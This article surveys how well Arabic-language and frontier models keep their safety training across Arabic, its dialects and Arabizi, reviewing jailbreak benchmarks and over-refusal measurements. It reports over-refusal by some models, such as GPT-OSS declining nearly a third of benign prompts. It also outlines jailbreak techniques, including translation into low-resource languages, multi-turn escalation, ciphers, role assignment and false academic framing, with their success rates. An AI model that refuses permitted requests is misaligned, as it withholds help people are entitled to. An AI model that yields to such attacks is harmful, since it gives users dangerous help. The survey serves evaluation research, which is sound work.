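# Safety alignment and jailbreak robustness of Arabic-language models

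## Arabic, safety tuning and the models concerned

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text which pieces tend to follow which, then uses those patterns to write one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Some of the text these models learn from concerns weapons, fraud or self-harm, so developers add *safety tuning*, which is further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or redirect the person asking. A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get an answer that safety tuning is meant to prevent.

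Safety tuning carries over unevenly from one language to another. Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *SalamahBench*, a test of Arabic models, cite earlier studies in which models that reliably refused harmful prompts in English gave unsafe answers to equivalent prompts in other languages. They attribute this to developers mostly reusing training data, labels and tests made for English when working on languages with fewer resources. Arabic is one of these languages, and it has more than 400 million daily users according to *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic models from Abu Dhabi. Those users write Arabic in several quite different ways, which makes the problem harder.

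### One sentence in six forms

Most Arabic speakers live with two kinds of Arabic, a situation that linguists call diglossia. *Modern Standard Arabic* (MSA) is the language of newspapers, schoolbooks and official letters. All Arab countries share it, and almost nobody speaks it at home. For conversation people use a *dialect*, and they increasingly write in it too. The main groups are Egyptian, Levantine (Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories), Gulf, and the Maghrebi dialects of North Africa, among them Moroccan Arabic, or Darija. Here is "I want to drink coffee now" in each:

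| Form | Written | Roughly pronounced |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد أن أشرب القهوة الآن | urīdu an ashraba al-qahwata al-ān |
| Egyptian | عايز أشرب قهوة دلوقتي | ʿāyiz ashrab ʾahwa dilwaʾti |
| Levantine | بدي أشرب قهوة هلق | biddi ashrab ʾahwe hallaʾ |
| Gulf | أبغى أشرب قهوة الحين | abgha ashrab gahwa al-ḥīn |
| Moroccan | بغيت نشرب قهوة دابا | bghīt nshrab qahwa dāba |
| Egyptian in Arabizi | 3ayez ashrab 2ahwa delwa2ty | as Egyptian above |

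The word for "coffee" looks almost the same in all five varieties, but the word for "now" is different in each. A reader who knows only MSA could misread the Moroccan verb, because *nashrab* means "we drink" in MSA. Dialect spelling has no official standard, so two Egyptians may well spell the same sentence differently.

The last row is *Arabizi*, informal Arabic written in Latin letters, with digits for some sounds the Latin alphabet lacks. It spread through phones and keyboards that had no Arabic letters, and remained in use after Arabic ones replaced them. Many people also use *code-switching*, mixing two languages or scripts in one message. For example, an Egyptian office worker might type "3ayez a-cancel el meeting".

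### Tokens

Before a model processes these sentences, a *tokenizer* cuts them into *tokens*, which are pieces from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a single character. Developers usually build the list by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the list is full. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get their own entries, while Arabic words, which are rare in it, stay in fragments. "Coffee" might then be one token and قهوة three or four.

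Arabic grammar makes this worse because it joins into one word much of what English writes as separate words. For example, the single word وسيكتبونها means "and they will write it".

The Jais Team counted 4.17 tokens per Arabic word for cl100k, OpenAI's tokenizer for its GPT-4 generation of models, and 1.86 for the Jais 3 tokenizer, whose training sample was roughly a quarter Arabic. A model that can take in 4,096 tokens at once would hold about 980 Arabic words at the first rate and about 2,200 at the second. Splitting words into more tokens makes Arabic slower and more expensive to process, and it may also make it harder for refusals learned in English to carry over to Arabic.

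### How a chat model becomes safe

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns grammar, facts and styles by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens, but it is not rewarded for refusing requests.

Arabic is usually a small part of that text. The Saudi model ALLaM was built for Arabic, but one version was trained on 4 trillion tokens of English and then 1.2 trillion of mixed English and Arabic, according to HUMAIN's *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*, its model card (the information page that accompanies a download). Large amounts of natural Arabic are also hard to find. The Jais Team describes Arabic web text as limited and noisy, much of it classical, religious or news prose. Jais 3 adapts an existing general model, K2 Horizon. In the main round of text used for the adaptation, natural Arabic web pages and literature made up about 19%, and machine-translated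 or machine-generated Arabic about twice that. The Arabizi came largely from converting 30 billion tokens of English web text, so most of the model's training text in that script was originally written by English speakers.

Cleaning the text can remove even more of it. The same team found that its filter's list of bad words was matching parts of harmless words, such as *zabūn* ("customer"). Correcting the list recovered 76.4% of the dialect documents it had removed.

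*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) follows pretraining. The developer collects example prompts, pairs each with the answer it wants, and trains the model to imitate those answers. For safety, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals. A careful developer also includes harmless requests that sound alarming, each with a proper answer. For Arabic models, the harmful examples may all be in English, or the Arabic ones may all be translated MSA. The developer then depends on transfer, meaning that the model treats a request in Moroccan Arabic the way it learned to treat the same request in English. The Jais Team cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that even benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, so teaching Arabic to an already safe English model may unintentionally remove some of its refusals.

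SFT shows the model only good answers, while *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) also shows it bad ones. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model to limit drift. If the better answer is a refusal and the worse one complies, DPO can clarify which requests the model should refuse where SFT left this vague. But preference pairs are scarcer than SFT examples. HUMAIN lists 7 million instructions and 260,000 preference pairs for the ALLaM model, and does not break either figure down by language or subject. A model can easily complete DPO without being trained on a single harmful request in dialect. Fanar's developers used DPO, while the Jais Team followed SFT with other methods.

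The remaining layers leave the model unchanged. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that whoever runs the model places before every conversation, and it can include rules about what to refuse. Its author may have written and tested those rules only in English, or there may be no system prompt at all. The ALLaM model works without one by default, so a company that downloads it and wants such rules has to write them.

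Finally, *safety classifiers*, or guard models, are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. One can check the user's prompt before the chat model sees it. Another can check the reply, either once it is complete or token by token as the model produces it, which lets the service cut an answer off partway. Abdelnasser and colleagues explain that some classifiers have a middle label for "controversial" text, and they expect two kinds of error from a classifier trained on translated or synthetic Arabic. It may miss harm expressed through euphemism, which people often use when discussing mental health or honour, and it may flag innocent text.

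These outer layers are part of a service and are not included in the model's files. Anyone can therefore run an *open-weight* model without them, because its parameters (the numbers set during training) are available to download and modify. In its model card, HUMAIN describes ALLaM as a component of a larger system and tells developers to add their own safety measures.

### Three numbers for refusals

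To find out whether all this works, testers send the model a set of harmful prompts and count what happens. When they deliberately hunt for weaknesses, the work goes by the name of *red-teaming*. A *judge*, either a person or another model, labels each reply. Three rates come out of it:

- The *harmful-prompt refusal rate* (H) is the number of harmful prompts that the model refuses, divided by the number of harmful prompts.
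- The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the number of harmful prompts that receive an answer judged unsafe, divided by the same total.
- The *benign refusal rate* (B), also called over-refusal, is the number of harmless prompts that the model refuses, divided by the number of harmless prompts.

H looks like the natural measure of safety, and on its own it is close to worthless. Suppose that a tester sends 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to three invented models:

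| Invented model | H | ASR | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Carefully tuned | 90% | 6% | 5% |
| Weak in dialect | 50% | 6% | 5% |

A model that refuses every prompt, including harmless ones, gets a perfect H and a perfect ASR. Only B, which is measured on harmless prompts, reveals the problem. Without harmless prompts, researchers cannot distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything.

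The other two rows show why H and ASR are separate measures. If refusals never count as unsafe, ASR can be at most 100% minus H. It is often lower, because a model can fail to refuse and still give nothing harmful. The carefully tuned model failed to refuse ten harmful prompts and answered six of them dangerously. The model that is weak in dialect failed to refuse fifty, but it misread forty-four of them and gave rambling answers. Its ASR is equally low because it misunderstood so many prompts, and would probably rise if its Arabic improved and its safety tuning stayed the same.

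The Jais Team cites results from MMLU-ProX, a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning, in which accuracy in Arabic trails English by 14.7 percentage points for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and 6.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Both models are now old. Models also tend to do worse in Arabic dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA).

All three rates also depend on what the tester counts as harmful. Abdelnasser and colleagues use twelve categories from ML Commons, an industry body that sets standards for testing AI. These range from violent crime and weapons of mass destruction to defamation, copyright infringement and unqualified medical advice, so an ASR of 10% can be much more or less serious depending on which categories the failures are in.

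### Who makes the models

Many Arabic speakers use general-purpose systems from American and Chinese companies, the leading ones of which are called frontier models. Four families of Arabic models also come from the Gulf, all with some form of state backing.

**Jais** comes from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, the American chipmaker Cerebras, and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42; earlier releases carried the name Inception. In October 2026, *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) reported the launch of the current version, Jais 3. It is a set of six open-weight models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The team rates the largest as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in Arabic.

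**Falcon** comes from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi. TII followed Falcon-Arabic with three models, which *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presented in January 2026. In October it launched three more, including "Falcon Emirati", according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026).

**ALLaM** began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, and is now with HUMAIN, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The name covers two models. Anyone can download the 7-billion-parameter model, whose card appears above, in an older or a newer revision, so a test result for "ALLaM 7B" means little unless the tester names the revision. HUMAIN (2025) introduced the other model, ALLaM 34B, as its flagship, together with a chat app, HUMAIN Chat. *UI-Level Evaluation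 of ALLaM 34B* describes the app as a closed web service, so a test run through it measures the model together with any system prompt and filters HUMAIN has added.

HUMAIN has since added a second Arabic model under its name, humain-m3. GDN Online reported in September 2026 that the Chinese company MiniMax built the 428-billion-parameter model on commission. HUMAIN first offered it as a research preview and aimed to release the weights in October, but only after safety training. The company is also continuing its own ALLaM family.

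**Fanar** comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) at Hamad Bin Khalifa University. *Fanar 2.0* (March 2026) describes the current version. The project also includes its own safety classifier, FanarGuard.

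## Tests that translate harmful prompts into Arabic

The most direct way to check whether refusals carry over to Arabic is to translate a harmful English prompt and send both versions to the same model. Only the language changes, so a higher ASR in Arabic should mean that the safety tuning has not fully transferred. This inference can fail because a translation can weaken a request and a model can misinterpret it. Even so, this method has produced most of the figures that compare Arabic with English.

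### The first results, in 2023

Two papers from October 2023 started this line of work. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Yue Deng and colleagues collected 315 harmful English prompts and had native speakers translate them into nine languages, including Arabic. Researchers still use the resulting test, MultiJail. The team grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Arabic was in the middle group with Korean and Thai, below Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese and above Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

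With translation alone, GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English prompts and 6.0% of the Arabic ones. For GPT-4 the figures were 1.0% and 3.5%, or 3 unsafe answers in English and 11 in Arabic. Bengali prompts got unsafe answers far more often, 28% of the time from GPT-3.5 and 13% from GPT-4. Deng's team then added a known jailbreak instruction to every prompt, which raised the rates much more than changing the language had. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 72% of the English prompts and 83% of the Arabic ones, and GPT-4 to 28% and 30%.

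The other paper is *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach. They translated 520 harmful English instructions with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4, and translated the replies back. Their best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests that worked in at least one of several low-resource languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 53% in Zulu alone and below 1% in English.

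Yong's team classed Modern Standard Arabic as a high-resource language, where Deng's team had classed it as medium-resource, and measured an attack success rate of about 4%. In both papers, attacks on GPT-4 succeeded a few percentage points more often in Arabic than in English, but far less often than in the languages that made headlines.

### An equation for unsafe answers

An ASR of 4% in Arabic and 1% in English could have several causes. The model's safety tuning may be weak in general, or weak in Arabic. A few of the prompts may also have become harder to recognise as harmful once translated. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reused MultiJail to separate these causes in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*

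The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, mostly the smaller and faster versions. They ran each model under up to four settings that control how random its answers are, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration received all 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, for a total of 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 (full instructions for the harmful act) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers counted any score below 4 as unsafe.

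The method comes from educational testing, where it has the name *item response theory*. Whether a student gets an exam question right depends on the student's ability and on the question's difficulty. If many students answer many questions, a statistician can estimate both at once. Here the student is a model configuration, the question is a prompt, and the right answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

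The function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. Inside it, ability is on the left of the minus sign and difficulty on the right. Four of the quantities carry the argument:

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Robustness: how reliably the model gives safe answers overall | Model |
| β | Prompt hardness: how easily this prompt draws an unsafe answer in English | Prompt |
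| γ | Language difficulty: how much harder all prompts are in this language | Language |
| τ | Language gap for one prompt: how much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict | Prompt and language |

The other two are adjustments. δ raises or lowers a model's robustness in one language, and α is larger for prompts that sharply separate safer models from less safe ones.

With α at 1, a hypothetical model with a robustness of 2 answers a prompt with a hardness of 0 safely 88% of the time in English. If Arabic adds a general difficulty of 0.3 and the model is 0.2 less robust in Arabic, the sum inside the brackets falls to 1.5 and the probability of a safe answer to 82%. If this particular prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Arabic, the sum falls to zero and the model answers safely only half the time, even though its Arabic is no worse than before and most other prompts still fail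 to jailbreak it.

English is the reference language, so γ, δ and τ are all zero there. If every prompt is harder in Arabic by the same amount, the predictions are identical whether the difference is assigned to γ or spread evenly over all the values of τ. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 *anchor* prompts that behaved much the same in every language and held their τ close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that pulls the remaining values of τ toward zero unless the data strongly support values further from zero. The anchors are a weak point because, in simulations, the selection did worse than choosing at random when half of the prompts were harder in translation and none easier, although it worked well when some were harder and others easier.

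On these estimates, Arabic looks like one of the easier cases. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the prompts outside the anchor set were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% for the other seven languages, including Arabic. None of the fifteen largest gaps is in Arabic. Prompts about theft and weapons had larger gaps than prompts about discrimination, but one prompt about stealing a car accounts for seven of the fifteen largest gaps, and its Bengali translation lost the criminal meaning.

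The team also tested whether prompts that gain more tokens in translation have larger gaps, and found essentially no relation (a correlation of 0.01). This is only partial evidence against the idea that splitting words into more tokens weakens refusals, because a penalty that affected all Arabic prompts equally would appear in γ, which the check did not measure.

In a final test, the team hid all results for one language and predicted them from the other nine. Given one safe and one unsafe response from the hidden language, the equation rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time on average. Predictions based only on each model's overall record did so 70% of the time. Whether an answer is safe seems to depend mostly on the model and the prompt, and that part can be learned without any Arabic data.

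### Models that were weakest in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations, so those 22 were safer in Arabic than in English. This is the opposite of what one would expect if safety tuning is mostly in English. The 22 were all sixteen configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's, and two of Anthropic's five. OpenAI's models followed the older pattern and were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese.

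The number 22 needs some care because four configurations of one model are nearly four copies of it. With one setting per model, 6 of 16 models were weakest in English, about the same proportion. DeepSeek's reversal involves small differences, since its ASR was around 3% over all ten languages. Grok's differences were larger. Its ASR, pooled over its configurations, was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Its versions that answer without first reasoning step by step reached 35.4% in English.

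Grok may not have understood the Bengali. Zhang's team had another model check the responses for signs of this, such as a request to rephrase the question in another language, and found them in 2.2% of cases. Removing these changed the rates by less than a percentage point. However, the check could only detect obvious confusion. It counted any refusal as proof of understanding, so a model that half understood a prompt and refused because it seemed harmful would have been counted as understanding it.

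Another possibility is that English speakers wrote the prompts using idioms that work best in English. The team repeated the test on XSafety, a second set of translated prompts, and again found that 22 of 53 configurations were weakest in English. The total was the same, but eight OpenAI configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. The reversal seems to be real, but which models show it depends on the prompts. That makes it hard to attribute to one company's training, even though the first results suggested that explanation. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the mechanism.

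The MultiJail team also did not measure over-refusal (B), which matters a good deal here because a model that tends to refuse unfamiliar input would refuse more in Bengali or Arabic and look safer in both. MultiJail contains some of the prompts needed to detect this problem. When the team rated how harmful each English prompt looked, 45 of the 315 were rated harmless or mostly harmless. One came from a person who wanted to protect a credit card from thieves, and the test gives a model a perfect score for refusing it.

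### Arabic figures for open models

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) measures both errors and gives an Arabic figure for each model. The researchers started from 200 prompts in HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Well-behaved models tend to refuse to translate such prompts, so they first replaced the harmful words with labelled blanks. A model then translated the harmless frame into each of 60 languages and filled in the blanks in that language, with harmful content for the test and innocent content for a matching set of benign prompts. Each prompt had several wordings and fillings, and an AI judge labelled the tested models' answers.

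| Model | ASR, original English | ASR, Arabic | ASR, average of translations | B, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (Alibaba) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B (Google) | 6.5% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Meta) | 13.0% | 3.4% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.0% | 13.9% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
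| Apertus-8B (Swiss AI Initiative) | 8.5% | 9.6% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss AI Initiative) | 8.5% | 9.1% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B (Swiss AI Initiative) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 25.1% |

For five of the eight models, the English and Arabic results are within about a point of each other. Gemma and Llama did better in Arabic. Only Olmo did much worse in Arabic, with no failures on the English originals and nearly 14% in Arabic. Some of that gap may come from differences in the prompts rather than from the language. The English column uses the 200 HarmBench prompts unchanged, while the Arabic column uses new wordings with new content in the blanks. HarmBench has also been public for years, so a developer could have trained on the English originals or close variants. A model that had learned to refuse those sentences would fail more often on any rewrite, and Olmo's Arabic figure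 is almost the same as its average over all the translations.

The last column shows that some models with low attack success rates (ASR) also refused many benign prompts. Arabic attacks on GPT-OSS almost never succeeded, but it refused nearly a third of the benign prompts across the 60 languages. That figure is probably too high, because human raters agreed only 65% of the time that a "benign" prompt was harmless. Qwen3.5 had an equally low ASR and refused 3.5% of the benign prompts, so a model can be hard to attack in many languages without refusing so many harmless requests.

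Model size may explain some of the poorer results elsewhere. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) includes a test of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model from the same company. Its ASR was 9.2% in English and either 13.8% or 14.8% in Arabic, depending on which system translated the prompts.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

All of these tests send one prompt and judge one answer. An attacker can instead start with an innocent request and work toward the harmful one over several turns. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compares the two approaches in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili (Swahili), isiXhosa and isiZulu. It does not test Arabic, but its results bear on translation as a method of attack.

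Translation alone rarely worked as an attack. Of seven commercial models, only DeepSeek's exceeded an ASR of 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski used only the 47 best-translated MultiJail prompts, so each of these percentages represents a handful of answers. They compare their results with the 83% failure rate that Deng's team found for GPT-3.5 in Swahili, and conclude that developers have since largely fixed this weakness. But the 83% comes from the part of the 2023 experiment that added a jailbreak instruction. With translation alone, GPT-3.5 failed on about 8% of the Swahili prompts. Translation alone was therefore much less effective in 2023 than their comparison implies, and it is impossible to tell from their data how much its effectiveness has fallen since.

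Multi-turn conversations succeeded far more often than single prompts. The 55 conversations replayed in the study came from a collection of jailbreaks that human testers had already carried out successfully in English. When replayed in English, they succeeded against Claude 3.5 Haiku 52.7% of the time and against GPT-4o-mini 83.6% of the time. Success rates ranged from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. Because every conversation had already worked in English, the selection favored English, so the differences between languages are less informative than the increase from single prompts to conversations.

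Native speakers then corrected the opening prompt and carried on the conversations themselves against three of the models. Average success over all five languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%:

| Language | Automatic | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski take this as evidence that translation quality decides whether such an attack succeeds. But success also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to improve, so translation quality is unlikely to be the full explanation. Unlike the automatic script, the human testers could read each reply and change their approach, and that alone may account for much of the increase. Better wording probably also helped, at least in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the automatic versions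 had drawn many nonsensical replies.

Other work found that language had less effect in long exchanges. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested multi-turn attacks in seven languages on AI agents, which are models that can use software tools. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between the languages. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu than in English.

In Arabic, a multi-turn attack would probably work much better than a translated prompt, as it does in English. An attacker would probably also lose less to garbled wording than in isiXhosa, because machine translation into Modern Standard Arabic is now good, but both of these are guesses rather than measurements.

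### The Arabic gap in frontier models

Public evidence is scarcest for the largest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers single harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic. The model gave a harmless response 94.7% of the time without a system prompt and 99.5% of the time in the company's own chat service, which adds one. It refused 0% and 0.3% of benign requests, respectively. These figures are averages over the seven languages, with no separate figure for Arabic.

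The average rate of harmful responses across languages limits how high the Arabic rate can be. In the chat service, 0.47% of responses were harmful. If all of these were in Arabic, the Arabic rate would be 3.3%, assuming each language had the same number of prompts, which the card does not confirm. For the model without a system prompt, the same calculation gives a maximum of 37%, which is too high to be informative. Companies that build their own products on the model get it without the system prompt.

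According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, 97.8% of that earlier model's responses were harmless overall, with minimal differences between the same seven languages.

When a single harmful request is translated into MSA, the safety gap between Arabic and English in a leading model is probably no more than a few percentage points, and some models may be safer in Arabic. GPT-4 was already within three points in 2023, and most of the open models tested in October 2026 were closer than that. This estimate rests on indirect evidence, because Zhang's team tested smaller commercial models, Neuwinger's team tested open ones, and Anthropic publishes only an average across languages. Developers could settle the question with little extra work by reporting Arabic results separately, since Anthropic, at least, already runs the prompts.

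These tests would also leave most Arabic use unexamined, even if they showed only a small gap between English and Arabic. Machine translation produces MSA, while many people type in dialect or Arabizi. Translated tests cover only the harms that the English speakers who wrote them thought of, and they keep the American agencies, slurs and public figures from the original prompts.

Neuwinger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this second limit. They made another version of their prompts in which a model replaced the generic content of some blanks with local groups, events and institutions, with the rest of the wording held fixed. Across all their languages, the local and generic versions had similar ASRs, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours that got through in either version got through in both.

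## Tests written by Arabic speakers, and what translation loses

Four Arabic tests published since 2024 have at least some questions written by Arabic speakers rather than translated. The tests measure different things, so their scores cannot be compared with each other.

### Exam questions and typed prompts

*AraTrust* (Alghamdi, Masoud and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 522 multiple-choice questions in MSA. It covers truthfulness, ethics, privacy, illegal activities, physical and mental health, unfairness and offensive language. The authors, all native Arabic speakers, wrote some of the questions and took others from exams, websites and existing datasets. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. GPT-4 scored 81% without worked examples and GPT-3.5 scored 79%. Jais 13B and AceGPT 13B, another Arabic model, both scored 65%, and the smaller AceGPT 7B scored 54%.

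These scores are weak evidence about refusals, because a model may correctly label breaking into an account as illegal and still explain how to do it. They also depend on the format of the prompt. GPT-4's score on illegal activities fell from 89% to 51% when the researchers placed five worked examples before each question, and the examples are unlikely to have removed its knowledge of the law. The test is also becoming too easy. In *Jais 2*, its report on the second generation of Jais models, the Jais Team (2026) gives scores of about 90% for both its own 70-billion-parameter model and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

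For *AraSafe*, Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) of QCRI, the institute that developed Fanar, collected more than 120,000 prompts from 110 people. The participants typed the prompts into a web page connected to a language model over three months. The researchers drew 12,141 prompts at random, and two annotators labelled each one as safe or as one of eight kinds of harm. The annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful and 82% of the time on the kind of harm.

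About a tenth of the prompts are harmful (1,258 by the paper's own category counts, or 1,254 according to Abdelnasser and colleagues). They are spread unevenly across categories, with 476 about illegal activities and 297 about violence, but only 29 asking for explicit content and 22 for misinformation. A single answer in the misinformation category therefore changes its failure rate by 4.5 percentage points.

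Mubarak and colleagues describe the prompts as naturally occurring. That description fits the wording but fits the intent less well, because participants were told to write prompts on subjects such as terrorism, blackmail and drug use to see how models would react. The participants also came from few countries, with 74 from Egypt, 23 from Syria, one from Saudi Arabia and none from the UAE or Qatar.

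AraSafe's large harmless portion makes it useful for measuring refusals. The original paper tested whether models could label the prompts correctly, not whether they would refuse them, but *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery* has since used 12,077 of the prompts to measure refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Many of the harmless prompts are probably too easy to reveal unnecessary refusals, though. A model that answers a question about the family's role in a child's identity might still refuse a medical question that sounds alarming.

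ALLaM 7B's scores varied widely with the type of test. *Jais 2* reports that it scored 84% on AraTrust but only 45% when labeling AraSafe prompts, including an added synthetic set, as safe or harmful. A model that labeled every prompt safe would have scored about the same on the labeling task.

### One answer, two verdicts

Another of the four tests mixes translated questions with new ones. For *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with 2,726 questions on general risks from a Chinese safety test. Native speakers translated these into English and then into Arabic, and the team replaced Chinese names, places and events with Arab ones.

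The other 3,073 questions cover Arab-world topics such as corruption, repression, religious customs and disputes between neighbouring countries. A native speaker who knew the region well drafted 1,024 direct questions. The team then wrote an indirect version of each that looked safer, and a harmless version that kept the sensitive words. The two parts total 5,799 questions.

GPT-4o judged the answers of five models. For contested political subjects it used two checklists, one for a government's viewpoint and one for its opposition's. For example, when asked whether the Lebanese government overlooks corruption, Jais answered that it does not and described the government's efforts to fight corruption. GPT-4o labelled this answer safe from the government's viewpoint and unsafe from the opposition's.

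| Model | Harmful answers, general questions | Harmful answers, regional questions (government view) | Harmful answers, regional questions (opposition view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 54.9% | 33.5% |
| Jais 30B | 17.7% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 23.1% | 56.0% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 77.5% | 53.1% |
| AceGPT 7B | 35.3% | 62.7% | 40.0% |

Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the models are much more vulnerable in Arabic, where 25% to 56% of answers were harmful, compared with less than 4% in English and Chinese. The 25% is GPT-4o's overall rate from the opposition's viewpoint, and the 56% is Llama 3's from the government's. The comparison is weak because more than half of the questions behind both Arabic figures are about Arab affairs and so were not included in the English and Chinese tests. MBZUAI's news article *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives*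 (2025) gives a higher total of about 3,500 harmful answers for GPT-4o, but it adds the two viewpoints together and so counts every failure on a general question twice.

The checklists probably produced many of the failures. Taken literally, the published list for questions about political repression requires an answer to reject the accusation to be safe for the government and to support it to be safe for the opposition, so a balanced answer would fail both tests.

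GPT-4o, the judge, also overcounted harmful answers. A native speaker checked a sample of 300 Arabic answers from five of the six risk areas. Based on the percentages in the paper, GPT-4o had labelled 42 of them harmful, while the native speaker agreed with 23 of those labels and found 8 harmful answers that GPT-4o had missed, for a total of 31.

The Jais 2 team came to a similar conclusion after reading a random sample of answers by hand. *Jais 2* reports that many answers the original method labelled unsafe were harmless, but does not give a number. The first item in the checklists for regional questions had asked whether the model refused to answer. The team changed it to also accept "an unbiased, politically correct response" that attacks none of the parties it mentions. They then replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge.

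Regional scores were much higher after the change. In the original study, Jais 30B gave safe answers to 82% of the general questions, 42% of the regional questions from the government's viewpoint, and 60% of those from the opposition's. A later 30-billion-parameter Jais model, scored by the new method, gave safe answers to 80% of the general questions and to 87% and 96% of the two regional sets. The new wording applied only to regional questions, and the general score hardly changed, so the wording probably accounts for most of the increase. The comparison is imperfect because Ashraf's team tested Jais through its web service, including its filters, and the later model was a different release.

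The Jais 2 team had an interest in the outcome, since it was scoring its own models and had based some of their safety training on this test's categories. But the new method did not put Jais 2 first. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 89% and 93% on the regional questions, while Fanar's 9-billion-parameter model scored 97% and 99%. The objection also seems right, because few people would call an even-handed answer about corruption unsafe in the way that instructions for a weapon are, even if it might annoy a government or its opponents.

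### Attacks written by Arabic-speaking testers

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents the Arabic Safety Index (ASAS), the main Arabic evidence on attempts to misuse a model that go beyond asking it a direct question. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the models it tested date from early 2025 or before. An anonymous version with the same title and results was under review for a conference in 2025.

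The testers worked in MSA through eight categories of harm, using eight kinds of attack:

- asking directly;
- escalating step by step;
- hiding the request in a code or cipher;
- posing a hypothetical scenario;
- framing the request as a story;
- giving a false academic or historical reason for it;
- assigning the model a role;
- switching suddenly from an innocent conversation to a harmful request.

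For each scenario they tried to get the most unsafe answer possible and recorded the prompt that worked best. This produced 801 prompts with a median length of 13 words, so the attacks did not need to be elaborate. Trained human raters then labelled the answers of seven models as safe, slightly unsafe, moderately unsafe or extremely unsafe. The table gives the percentage of safe answers:

| Category (share of prompts) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ALLaM 7B | GPT-4o | Fanar | Jais 30B | Mistral Saba | Command R7B Arabic |
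|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All prompts** | 68 | 58 | 54 | 50 | 49 | 45 | 43 |
| Violence and hate (22.9%) | 85 | 76 | 76 | 71 | 74 | 61 | 60 |
| Bias (8.5%) | 75 | 69 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 60 | 54 |
| Sexual content (13.4%) | 76 | 64 | 54 | 64 | 45 | 37 | 38 |
| Islamic and Arab culture (25.3%) | 66 | 54 | 57 | 31 | 43 | 52 | 44 |
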